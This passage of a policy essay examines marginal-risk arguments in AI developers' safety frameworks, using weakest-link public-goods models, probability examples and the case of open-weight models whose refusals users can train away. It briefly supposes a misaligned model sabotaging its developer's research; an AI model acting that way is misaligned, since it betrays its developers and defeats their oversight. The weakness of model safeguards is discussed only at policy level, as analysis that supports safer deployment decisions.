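OpenAI's clause and part of Anthropic's policy rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other models already pose. The case for using it is that if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model deprives legitimate users of it without stopping the attack. The students who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 paid for effort that achieved nothing, and a developer could reasonably want to avoid the same mistake.

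Anthropic sets conditions on its own use of this argument. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its marginal effect on that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of proceeding and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small.

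The main objection to marginal-risk arguments is that every developer can make them at once. If two models would each give an attacker the same help, either developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would change nothing, even though withdrawing both would prevent the attack. Each argument treats the other model's availability as fixed, although that model's developer may be making the same calculation.

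Small additions also accumulate. If the weakest available model lets an attacker succeed 50% of the time, adding a model whose safeguards fail 5% of the time raises the attacker's chance to 52.5%, assuming the two fail independently. Ten such models raise it to 70%, and the tenth adds only 1.6 percentage points. The argument that a new model adds little risk therefore becomes easier to make as the total risk grows, because each new model is compared with what the least careful developer has already released.

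Comparisons like FAR.AI's help outsiders check a developer's claim that a competitor is less careful, and they embarrass the lowest-ranked developers. But they also give every other developer evidence that someone else is worse.

A developer making a marginal argument should therefore give a reason to think that the other model will remain available and poorly protected. Anthropic's definition refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems." FAR.AI says known defenses could fix every weakness it found, so the weakness of today's least protected commercial model may be avoidable. A developer that relies on that weakness should at least have to reconsider its argument when the model improves.

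### Attackers who don't try every model

Some attackers won't find the weakest model, although the comparison with Anarchia assumes they will, just as the sea comes in over the lowest dike. They may not know which model it is, may lack access to it, or may give up after a refusal. Each attempt also gives a company another chance to notice them and alert the police.

An example with four equally capable models shows how much this matters. A weakly protected model always helps the attacker, and a strongly protected one never does. The attacker tries the models in random order and, after each refusal, has a 50% chance of giving up or getting caught.

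| Weak models out of four | Attacker gets help | Under a strict weakest-link rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 47% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 100% |
| 3 | 88% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The first poorly protected model adds the most risk, but each additional one increases it further. A developer that improves its safeguards still prevents some attacks, even if another model stays poorly protected. FAR.AI allows for this when it writes that security greatly depends on "the weakest collection of reachable, frontier models," not on a single model.

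Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original paper, describes a family of rules that fits such cases. It ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A weight of 1 on every contribution gives total effort, and a weight of 1 on the smallest with 0 on the rest gives the weakest-link rule. In the example with four models, the weights are about 0.47, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.13, from least to best protected. The least protected model counts almost four times as much as the best protected one, but the other three together count for slightly more than half of the total. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, list even dike building among the less extreme cases.

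The weights depend on the attacker. The strict weakest-link rule comes close to describing a well-funded group that can test every model in secret, but an impulsive person with one account may never try another model after the first refusal. Developers therefore have more reason to strengthen safeguards against amateurs, even when a competitor hasn't.

### Differences in capability, and models anyone can download

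The least protected model isn't always the most dangerous one. If an advanced model would give an attacker a 30% chance of success without safeguards, and its safeguards fail 5% of the time, the attacker's overall chance is 1.5%. That is higher than the chance from a less capable, unprotected model that gives the attacker a 1% chance of success. A comparison of safeguards should therefore include only models that can provide the help in question.

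This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their original developers can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, and users can train away the model's refusals. If such a model can do a harmful task well, the minimum level of protection against that task is already low, and nobody can raise it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may help, because downloaded copies will also lack what the model never learned.

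However, open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months. During that time, only the closed models have the newest capabilities, so their safeguards protect the public. Defenders can use the delay to repair software or prepare for new kinds of attack. The marginal argument is therefore weak for a company with a new capability, even if dozens of unprotected models exist, and grows stronger as those models catch up. A developer that cites those models should compare their current capabilities with its own model's for each type of harm.

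### Protection that doesn't depend on the weakest developer

Brooks doubts that the lowest dike decides the outcome even on Anarchia. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. An owner who doesn't trust the other can build a dike along their own coast and across the middle of the island, and stay dry whatever the neighbor does. Protecting both halves this way takes five lengths of dike, each as long as one side of the island, with three built by the cautious owner and two by the neighbor. If they cooperated, they would need only four.

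Potential victims of AI misuse can also add their own defenses. A hospital that fixes its software flaws is harder to attack with any model, including one with weak safeguards. But many hospitals, companies and laboratories would each have to pay for such protection, whereas a few developers could prevent some of the attacks by better protecting their models.

The analogy with the lowest dike doesn't hold for accidents caused by a company's own models, because a misaligned model can sabotage its developer's research without searching for the weakest company. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of such a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one is 4.9%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to 4.0%, even if the other four do nothing. A competitor's poor safeguards may weaken the case for blocking a misuse that the competitor's model already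 allows, but they give no company a reason to be less careful about what its own models might do.
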